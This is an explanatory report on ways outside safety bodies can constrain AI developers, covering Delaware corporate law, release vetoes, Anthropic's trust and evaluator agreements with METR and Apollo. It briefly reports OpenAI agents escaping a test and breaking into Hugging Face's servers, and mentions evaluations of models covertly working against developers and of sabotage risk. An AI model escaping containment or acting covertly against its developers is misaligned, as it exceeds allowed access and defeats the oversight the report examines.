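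A body can also be too independent. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to create an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. That board largely chose its own members, investors had little control over it, and the arrangement eventually broke down. Governance Intelligence describes a paper that gives the name "Ben & Jerry's risk" to the danger that insulated guardians overreach and damage both the investors and the mission. Yoshino and Lemos' terms would make overreach harder to correct, because a body that controls its own membership and cannot lose its funding has little reason to listen when it is wrong, though a narrow remit limits the damage it can do.

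### How far a Delaware board can bind itself

Directors often sign contracts that limit their successors. A ten-year lease on a data centre, for example, binds whoever sits on the board in year nine. Legal problems arise when a contract gives an outsider control over how the directors govern, because section 141(a) puts the company's affairs under the board's direction unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise.

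For decades, Delaware courts asked whether an agreement substantially took away the directors' duty to use their own best judgement on management matters, a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). In February 2024, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for company disputes, used that test in a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company.

Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) explains that the bank Moelis & Co had signed an agreement intended to keep its founder, Ken Moelis, in control after it went public. The board needed prior consent from Moelis' holding entity for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, appointing or removing senior officers and signing material contracts. A pension fund that owned stock in the bank sued. The court remarked that with these requirements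 in place "the Board is not really a board", and held that together they violated section 141(a) and were void.

The court did not say whether it would have upheld a shorter list. A single veto over the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities would leave a developer's directors free to set budgets, hire executives and borrow. A stockholder could reply that releasing models is the core of an AI developer's business, so even one veto restricts the directors too much.

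The Court of Chancery also distinguished contracts for doing business with outsiders from contracts that restrict how a company's board may decide. A cloud provider's agreement to host only models that have passed certain safety tests would look like ordinary commerce, while a safety body's standing veto looks more like a restriction on the board.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision. The pension fund had sued nearly ten years after the agreement was signed, and the court ruled that this was too late under laches, a doctrine that bars claims after unreasonable delay (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the consent requirements were valid.

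To apply laches, however, the court had to decide whether the requirements, if defective, were void or voidable. A void agreement never has any effect, however long the plaintiff waits to sue, while a voidable one stands until a court annuls it, and the company can defend or repair it. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were at worst voidable, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter.

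J. Travis Laster, the judge who had decided *Moelis* in the Court of Chancery, later heard *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, a case over similar consent rights at an insurance company. Laster (2026) reads the Supreme Court's ruling as accepting that a charter can contain even very detailed consent rights, including rights over decisions that some lawyers had thought no charter could take from a board. Laster also reads it as implying that the holder of such a right need not take on directors' fiduciary duties, which calls into question the older view that those duties come with the power. These are a trial judge's inferences from a ruling that avoided the main question, and the Supreme Court may not agree with all of them.

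This ruling helps a safety body that has an ordinary contract. Its veto would probably take effect when the parties signed and become harder to challenge each year. But a stockholder who sued promptly could still ask a court to annul it.

### Section 122(18) and the holder of one share

Delaware's legislature responded to the 2024 *Moelis* decision without waiting for the appeal, adding section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024. The section also covers earlier agreements, but not lawsuits already pending, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *“Market Practice” 2024 DGCL Amendments Become Effective* (2024). Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to sections 242, 275 and 312 only, so section 122(18) remains as the legislature passed it.

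The Delaware Code's current *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation make certain contracts with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). In such a contract, the corporation can agree not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the approval of "1 or more persons or bodies". It must receive something of value in return (consideration), and the board decides how much is enough. A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid the same term in a charter.

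The section sets no minimum shareholding, so on a literal reading, a developer could sell a safety body one share and sign a contract that requires the body's approval before certain releases. The body's promise to review models within 30 days could serve as the consideration. Because the section also covers prospective stockholders, the body could sign before it received the share.

The contract is most open to challenge on the requirement that stockholders contract "in its or their capacity as such". A safety body would want its veto because it understands dangerous models, and would hold its single share only to satisfy the statute. A stockholder challenging the contract could argue that the body had signed as a safety reviewer rather than as a stockholder. The body could answer that the legislature set no minimum and left the value of the exchange to the board. No Delaware court appears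 to have decided the point.

A developer could reduce this risk by making the contract with a stockholder that has a real stake. For example, OpenAI Group could agree with the OpenAI Foundation not to release certain models without approval from a named external safety body. The section allows this because the "persons or bodies" who give approval do not have to be the stockholder who signs the contract. The contract should give the safety body its own right to sue, because otherwise the safety body would depend on the Foundation to enforce the veto.

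Section 122(18) answers an objection under section 141(a), but stockholders could still claim that directors breached their fiduciary duties by signing such a contract. The *Goosehead* settlement released only claims that the agreement in that case and related provisions were invalid on their face, leaving fiduciary claims open. Directors should therefore record why they thought an outside veto served the company and its public benefit.

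| | Contract with a body that owns no stock | Contract with a stockholder under section 122(18) | Charter provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against a section 141(a) challenge | Uncertain, especially in the first years | Strong for a genuine stockholder, untested for a body with one share | Strong, because section 141(a) allows exceptions in the charter |
| Who can change it | The developer and the body together | The developer and the other parties together | Normally the board and a majority of the voting stock |
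| Main weakness | A stockholder may persuade a court to annul it | The body may not count as contracting as a stockholder | Stockholders can vote to remove it |

Laster notes that any charter can be amended, but a charter can make a provision harder to remove by requiring a supermajority, a unanimous vote or the consent of a particular class of stock. A company can create a class of stock for an outside body, as Anthropic did with the Class T shares that carry its trust's power to choose directors.

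### Who can sue, and what a court can order

The parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, but a hospital patient whose treatment stops because criminals used a prematurely released model normally cannot, unless the contract was meant to give such patients enforceable rights. Enforcement therefore depends on the safety body, which needs money for lawyers. Part of its trust fund should be reserved for this, since a developer is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit against itself.

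Damages are a poor remedy here because they normally compensate the claimant's own loss, and the safety body loses almost nothing when the developer ignores it. The hospitals and patients bear the harm. Even if a court found a clear breach, it might still award the body only a token sum.

The parties can agree in advance on a fixed payment for a breach. Courts generally enforce such a clause if the real loss is hard to measure and the sum is a reasonable estimate of it, but not if the sum is a penalty meant to deter breach. A safety body's own loss is so small that a payment large enough to deter a developer may look like a penalty.

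A court order to keep a promise is much more useful than damages. Courts can make such an order when money would be an inadequate substitute, and executives who disobey it risk punishment for contempt. Section 122(18) expressly makes the corporation subject to the remedies available under the law that governs the contract. If the contract is well drafted, Schuett and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic when they wrote that contractual liability is the worst legal consequence for a company that defies an ethics board. A judge still has discretion to refuse the order, so the contract should record both sides' agreement that an unapproved release would cause harm that money could not repair.

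The order also has to come in time. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, a court can order it to switch the model off. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy them and no order can retrieve the copies. A body that learns of such a release from the news is too late, so it needs perhaps two weeks' notice of any planned release to ask a judge for a temporary order beforehand.

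Ending the contract is usually the worst response, because it frees the developer from the veto, though it can embarrass the company. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon later set up a new board, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. A company is likely to replace members who resign in protest with people who have less power.

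### Why a fixed payment may not stop an early release

Suppose a safety body refuses to approve a model until the developer has spent 12 weeks improving its safeguards. The developer expects the model to earn $40 million a week in profit, and the contract sets damages for an unapproved release at $50 million.

If the developer releases the model at once, it earns an extra 12 × $40 million = $480 million. After paying the body $50 million, it keeps $430 million of that. A developer that cares only about money would therefore pay the $50 million and ignore the body.

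The developer may not expect to pay the full $50 million. If it thinks the body has a 60% chance of winning in court, the expected cost of the breach is 0.6 × $50 million = $30 million. To cancel out the profit, the damages would have to be at least $480 million ÷ 0.6 = $800 million, and more if reaching customers before a competitor brings a lasting advantage.

A payment that grows with the delay would match the profit more closely. At $70 million a week for the 12 weeks, the total would be $840 million and the expected cost $504 million, slightly more than the developer stood to gain. But a judge might well call $840 million a penalty when the body had lost so little. A safety body should therefore treat fixed damages as a supplement to a court order. It should also direct the money to an unconnected charity, because a body that collected $840 million from a breach would have a financial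 interest in refusing approval.

### Emergencies, amendments and expiry

A developer will want an exception for emergencies, and sometimes the public will need one too. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in a released model, the developer should be able to install a corrected version without waiting 30 days for approval. A competitor's launch should not count as an emergency. The contract can limit the exception to changes that reduce risk, and require the developer to notify the body within a day and undergo a full review afterwards.

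Directors may also want to be able to override the body. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the company's board do so by the same voting majority as the ethics board. If a safety body refused a release by five votes to two, a seven-member board of directors would need at least five votes to go ahead. This keeps the final decision with people who owe fiduciary duties, but the body's decision binds the chief executive more firmly than it binds the board.

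The *Goosehead* settlement contains a stricter kind of exception, known as a fiduciary out. The insurance company's founders had a right to approve mergers, large share issues and other major actions. Under the settlement, the board can act without their approval if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it. The board must normally give the founders notice and a chance to address a board meeting first, and they can challenge its reasoning in court.

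A fiduciary out on those terms might weaken a safety body's veto less than it first appears. Since directors of a public benefit corporation may lawfully choose caution over revenue, they would find it hard to show that their duties made a release necessary. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions would make this harder still. Directors of a developer close to bankruptcy would have a better argument, since a delay might destroy the company and its public benefit. A looser clause that let directors override the body whenever they thought it "advisable" would reduce the veto to little more than advice.

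Neither party can normally amend a contract alone, but the body may agree to weaker terms because its members want the developer to renew their funding. Publishing every amendment would at least let outsiders see this happen. The developer may also avoid the veto without an amendment, for example by releasing the model through a subsidiary or by calling a launch to a million users a "preview". The contract should therefore cover affiliated companies and define a release by who gains access to the model.

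Most contracts also expire, so a developer that dislikes its safety body can wait for the term to run out, and may hold back a disputed model until then. The parties can discourage this by settling any renewal at least a year before the contract ends and by keeping the veto in force for every model whose training began during the term.

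## Giving an outside body the power to choose directors

An outside body that chooses a company's directors can influence everything the board decides for as long as it keeps that right, but it has to work through directors who may disagree with it. A veto in a contract, by comparison, covers only the decisions the contract lists and usually expires.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the clearest example at an AI developer, because its members own no part of the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original 2023 design, which the three helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The current terms are in the prospectus the company filed on 26 October 2026 and amended in November.

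### How the trust works

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board. The owners of the clothing company Patagonia moved all its voting shares into a purpose trust in 2022. But *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that Patagonia has no outside investors who might object to its decisions. Anthropic, by contrast, has raised more than $140 billion from investors.

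The trustees' power comes from Class T, a special class of Anthropic stock that lets its holder elect and remove some directors. The stock pays no dividends and would bring the trust nothing if the company closed down. Under the original plan, the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Serving trustees choose their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term so that the other trustees regularly reconsider the appointment. The company therefore doesn't decide who is reappointed, but a trustee who often disagrees with the others could lose the seat within a year.

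A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or when a request would clearly take unreasonable effort for little benefit. Neither exception would give the company a good reason to withhold a model's safety test results, but Morley and colleagues offer these only as examples, so the agreement may contain others.

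The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions. Fried and Reiter found that the charter in force before the prospectus required five days' notice of some major transactions, such as a merger. The trust could not veto them. A model release would not normally count as such a transaction, so the trustees have to learn about releases in other ways, such as by attending board meetings. They often attend, according to Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

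### What changed in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic's board had grown from five seats to seven, and the trust could choose four of the directors. The prospectus kept that majority but changed the voting structure. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the prospectus creates five classes of common stock, of which only Class A is for sale.

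| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
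| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, with some legal exceptions | Yes |

The biggest change under the new terms is the founders' single Class F share, which carries more votes than all Class A shares combined. The founders therefore decide the elections of directors whom the trust does not choose. In 2023, ordinary and preferred stockholders elected those directors. The trust now holds one Class T share instead of several, but this does not change its power.

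Anthropic also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and the Class F share has ended, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL. This could limit the trust's power to remove directors, because section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders remove directors of such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. The trust will need a charter that clearly preserves its right to remove directors for any reason.

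### From an objection to a delayed release

If the trustees learned that Anthropic would release a model in ten days, and most of them thought its safeguards were inadequate, they could not order a delay. Section 141(a) puts the company's management under the board, and the Class T share carries no right to instruct anyone. The directors the trust chose owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, so they must use their own judgment.

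The quickest course is to persuade those four directors. If all four agree, the board can order a delay even if the other three directors object. Delaware boards can act without a meeting only by unanimous written consent, so a disputed delay requires a meeting.

If one of the four refuses, the motion fails by three votes to four. The trustees would then have to remove that director, elect another and hope the new one agrees with them. If two refuse, the trustees would have to replace both. Any new director would also need time to read the evidence and question staff. One who voted an hour after joining the board would struggle to show that the decision was informed, and might lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

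| The trust's four directors | Steps needed | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| All support a delay | The board meets and votes 4–3 | One to three days |
| At least one refuses, but the trustees have replacements ready | The trustees vote, the new directors study the evidence, and the board votes 4–3 | One to two weeks |
| At least one refuses, and the trustees have no replacements | A search for candidates, then the same steps | Two to six months |

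These times are rough estimates. The middle one allows about three days for the trustees to reach a decision, a day for the paperwork and up to a week for the new directors to prepare. It also assumes that the charter lets the trust act in writing, without a stockholders' meeting. In this example, the trustees might just succeed with ten days' notice of the release, but they would have no chance with two. They could save months by keeping a standing list of vetted candidates who have agreed to serve.

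The chief executive could release the model while this was going on, because management decides by default. The trust's directors could reverse that default in advance by passing a rule that any model above a stated danger level needs the board's approval. They could then stop a release by withholding their votes. A three-to-three split on a six-member board would also block the release, whereas without the rule it would defeat a motion to delay and let the release go ahead.

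A board majority may not be enough for every decision. The charter that Fried and Reiter examined allowed some decisions to require either the consent of a particular investor-elected director or the votes of at least 61% of the board. Without that director's consent, the trust's four directors, who made up 57% of the seven-member board, would have needed a fifth vote. An unpublished investors' rights agreement specified these decisions. Such agreements normally end when a company lists its shares, but anyone relying on a board majority should still check which decisions require more.

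The same charter did protect the trust from having its influence diluted by directors it had not chosen. Anthropic needed the trust's consent to change the size of the board, unless it was adding seats and the trust would fill at least half of them. If the company added two seats, the trust would choose at least five of nine directors, and if it added four, at least six of eleven.

### Replacing the chief executive

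The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As NDTV Profit explains, the prospectus gives the trust power only over who sits on the board. To replace Amodei, the trustees would again need four directors who agreed with them.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, was one of the trust's four directors in April 2026. If she opposed the dismissal and the other three supported it, the trustees would have to replace her before the board could pass it. Dario Amodei could also stay on the board afterwards, because the trust cannot remove directors whom other stockholders elected.

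The votes could take anywhere from a day to several months, as they could for a delayed release. The board could appoint an interim chief executive at the same meeting, but finding a permanent one would probably take another three to nine months.

Employees might not accept the change. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fried and Reiter's shorter account of their research. Anthropic's trustees could replace every director they had chosen and still fail to persuade the staff to stay.

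Anthropic's investors and clients asked at the time whether the same thing could happen there. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024) reported that Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told them it could not. By 2026, however, the trust had the legal power to assemble a board majority that could dismiss the chief executive. Israel meant to reassure investors, but trustees would have much less influence over a chief executive they could never realistically replace.

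### Who can overrule the trust

The founders can use the Class F share to choose the other three directors and decide most other stockholder votes, but not to elect or remove the trust's directors. Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of the seven control the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Weinberg and Pau reported that Dario Amodei owns about 2% of Anthropic and that the founders' stakes are roughly equal. Four founders who together own about 8% of the company can therefore cast 50.1% of the votes, and issuing more shares will not dilute their voting power.

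The trust's own powers are open to amendment. The 2023 design allowed for this in three ways:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board;
- a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic calls the last of these a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the figure when they announced the trust.

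Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from a close reading of the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees would vote with their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This arrangement may protect the trust from investors who want faster profits. It offers less protection in a dispute with the founders, since many employees are likely to side with them.

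The effect of a supermajority requirement depends on whose votes count. Suppose a company with a similar founders' share required 75% of all votes to abolish its trust. If that share counted, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 percentage points, about half of what the other stockholders hold. If it did not count, the founders would start with only the votes on their ordinary shares. An outside body negotiating for appointment rights should therefore get both the required percentage and the list of eligible voters in writing.

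The trust was designed to make Anthropic's board more independent of management, but its power to elect most of the directors also exempts the company from one of Nasdaq's independence rules. Nasdaq, where Anthropic plans to list, treats a company controlled in this way as a "controlled company", which does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's article, Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

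### Late appointments and empty seats

The trust was slow to use its rights. It was due to choose a majority of the board by May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raised $6 billion. Time reported in May 2024 that the company had raised $7 billion in the previous year. Unless some of that money did not count toward the $6 billion, the trust could have chosen a majority about two years before it did.

Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust formed a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, pieced together a timeline from public announcements and concluded that the company was probably counting Daniela Amodei as one of them. Fried and Reiter also list her among the trust's four directors. The trust had therefore brought in only three of the seven directors from outside the company.

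Jay Kreps, one of those three, left the board on 22 May, 38 days after the announcement. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, so the trust would lack a majority until it filled the seat. Kingston later wrote that he had seen no timetable for doing so.

The trust was designed for five trustees but was down to three by August 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy expert; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. If they decide by majority, two of them can choose four of the directors of a company that expects a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

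The most recent trustee to leave was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court. He joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. An agreement could therefore bar trustees from taking a job there for, say, two years after they leave.

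### The argument over the failsafe

Critics have long argued that the trust may be too weak to stop anything stockholders want. They also say that Anthropic has published too little for anyone to tell. The stockholders' power to abolish the trust can have an effect even if they never use it, because trustees who know about it may avoid a confrontation. Outsiders would then see only that the trust and the company seemed to agree.

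Others doubt that the trustees have the right expertise. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kingston thought the current three might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but concerns about losing control of AI less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger. Mowshowitz wrote that the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

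Anthropic defended the failsafe in 2023 by saying that the trust was an experiment. The company argued that such structures are rarely right the first time, so it needed a way to correct the trust even if the trustees refused. It said the threshold would rise because Anthropic would learn from experience and the stakes would grow.

Fried and Reiter give a stronger reason in their study of how the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's broke down. The brand's independent directors harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what the directors wanted. In 2021 they announced, against the wishes of the brand's owner, Unilever, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. The boycotts and lawsuits that followed cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to go on selling there permanently.

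On this view, a failsafe protects the mission as well as the investors, because it discourages trustees from overreaching. Fried and Reiter expect stockholders to use the failsafe mainly against unreasonable trustees and to leave the trust alone when humanity is really at risk, either because they agree with the trust or because they fear public criticism.

That prediction assumes stockholders can tell the two situations apart. The evidence about a new model is often ambiguous, and a warning that later proves correct may look unreasonable to people who stand to lose billions of dollars from a delay. The research also draws on few cases, because Fried and Reiter found only three companies with this kind of conflict between investors and guardians, one of which sold ice cream. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

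A waiting period might address both sides' concerns. Stockholders could keep the power to abolish the trust, but a vote to do so would take effect only after 90 days, and the trustees could publish their objections in the meantime. Stockholders could still remove a trust that had become unreasonable, but they could not use this power to release a disputed model quickly.

### What the trustees owe

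The trustees are not directors of Anthropic and do not owe it a director's duties merely because they choose its directors. But as trustees they have fiduciary duties to follow the terms of their trust, act in good faith and take reasonable care. Delaware law lets a trust agreement relax many of these duties, though the agreement cannot excuse wilful misconduct. Delaware law can also impose duties on stockholders who control a company, which is a separate source of possible liability.

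A fiduciary duty normally benefits someone in particular, but the trustees of a purpose trust owe their loyalty to the purpose, so its wording matters a great deal. A trust that supports a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey. Fried and Reiter explain that the trustees would breach their duty by appointing directors who put other aims ahead of profit, because the school depends on the money.

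Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company strikes the balance that the law requires of a public benefit corporation, so they are not free to consider safety alone. The trust's purpose does not rank safety first either, and Fried and Reiter observe that trustees could always choose to put investors' interests first.

The trust agreement gives enforcement rights to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. These groups can sue only over a breach of the trust's terms, but they are far more likely to sue trustees for being too cautious than for being too lenient. A hospital patient harmed by a released model could not sue the trustees for failing to act. Attorneys general normally enforce charitable trusts, but Fried and Reiter describe this one as noncharitable.

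A body that copied this design could correct the imbalance if its trust agreement named an independent enforcer, such as a retired judge or a safety organisation with money set aside for legal costs. The enforcer could go to court if the trustees left board seats empty or ignored a serious warning.

### A share that carries a veto

A company can instead create a share whose holder must consent before the company takes certain actions. Lawyers often call this a golden share. In 2025, for example, the US government received one in U.S. Steel that lets it block several decisions, including moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

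A veto is a much simpler way to stop a release than the power to choose directors. Anthropic's trustees have to agree among themselves and then find four directors who agree with them. The holder of a veto share only has to refuse consent, which could take a day. A refusal would also leave the chief executive and the board in place, so it might provoke less resistance from staff than a change of leadership.

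But the holder can do nothing about a chief executive who conceals test results or cuts the safety team's budget. A body that can choose directors can address those problems too. The OpenAI Foundation can both choose OpenAI Group's directors and halt a release. It can also block certain major transactions and changes to the company's public benefit.

Anthropic could give its trust a similar combination by attaching a narrow veto to the Class T share, for instance over models above a stated danger level. This would require a charter amendment, and the founders' 50.1% would probably decide the stockholders' vote on it.

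## Securing access to information and the right to publish

An external safety body with no vote can still change a decision if it sees the evidence and can publish its view. Even before publication, staff who know an outsider will read their test results have a reason to test properly. Managers who receive a critical draft can fix the problem before customers, investors, regulators and the company's own directors hear about it.

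Access to information and the right to publish are each much less useful without the other. A body that sees only what the developer releases can add little to what other critics write. A body that sees everything but needs permission to publish can only try to persuade the company in private.

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about safety. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. METR seems to have influenced Anthropic's written argument, but not the release of a model.

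The effects of METR's work at OpenAI are less certain. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let METR's staff and a researcher from another safety group who was working for METR spend six days in its offices, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR published its findings in late August. On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. But Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, so Altman may have been responding to a competitor as much as to METR.

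### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Before they reached any agreement, evaluators and developers argued over who would control publication. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

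On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

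METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, including the three categories that METR cannot see. METR can describe the redactions and dispute them in public, provided it does not reveal the removed information.

The agreement belongs to a system of three tiers that Anthropic is still developing:

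| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None announced |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

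The first tier lets the developer publish praise and withhold criticism. If SecureBio's review never appeared, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had blocked it or SecureBio had not finished it. A body that accepts such terms should at least keep the right to announce that it completed a review and that the developer refused permission to publish it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

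| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | A narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
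| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Within these limits, the assessors have broad access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

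Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding only because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

OpenAI states in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it can also request a delay in publication. A delay matters most just before a launch. If an assessor finished a critical report four days before a model's planned release and agreed to wait three weeks, the public would not see the report until more than two weeks after the release. An agreement should therefore cap the total delay and let the assessor publish at once if a launch is imminent.

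OpenAI's rules on talking to employees are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI approves a list of people whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations.

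Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, whereas METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the company's practices. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027, which would draw on information about how test results affect model release decisions. This assessment would come much closer to the decisions an external safety body wants to influence.

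### Terms to negotiate

A body should define its access by category, because it cannot request a document it has never heard of. An agreement should therefore cover "all safety test results for models above a stated size, including unreleased models" rather than list specific reports. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on each company's most capable internal models and the unedited text of the models' reasoning. A body should also ask for internal messages about safety incidents, since a polished report may leave out what worried the people who wrote it. A developer that refuses a request should have to give a reason in writing.

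The developer will reasonably ask how the body protects the information it sees. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Working only on the developer's laptops, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces this risk. But it lets the developer watch the body's staff work, so they need a separate place for private discussions and drafts.

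The safety body should choose which staff to interview and speak to them without managers present. It should not have to tell the developer who said what.

If there are no deadlines, a developer can delay a report for months without rejecting it. A contract could give the developer five working days to supply a document and ten to propose redactions to a draft, after which the body may publish. A shorter period should apply when a release is close.

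The contract should list every permitted ground for redaction. A ground such as "confidential information" is too broad, because it covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. The body also needs to see the full text of any safety report it reviews, so that it can judge what the developer removed. Anthropic gave METR its complete report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its March 2026 review, METR considered how much Anthropic had cut from the public version and whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound. In a 2025 review of an earlier report, METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

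A safety body's right to dispute redactions in public puts pressure on the developer but does not restore the missing words. The body and the developer could appoint a third party, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, to read the redacted passage and rule on it within a week.

An external safety body's payment should not depend on what it finds or on whether the developer wants another report. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

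The contract should cover termination, which is easy to overlook while relations are good. A developer that can cancel at any time can do so when it sees a critical draft. The safety body should therefore have the right to finish and publish any report it has begun, under the same redaction rules, and to announce that the developer ended its access.

### The test: METR's report on accelerating research

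From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. AI that greatly accelerates its own development could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. METR received data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

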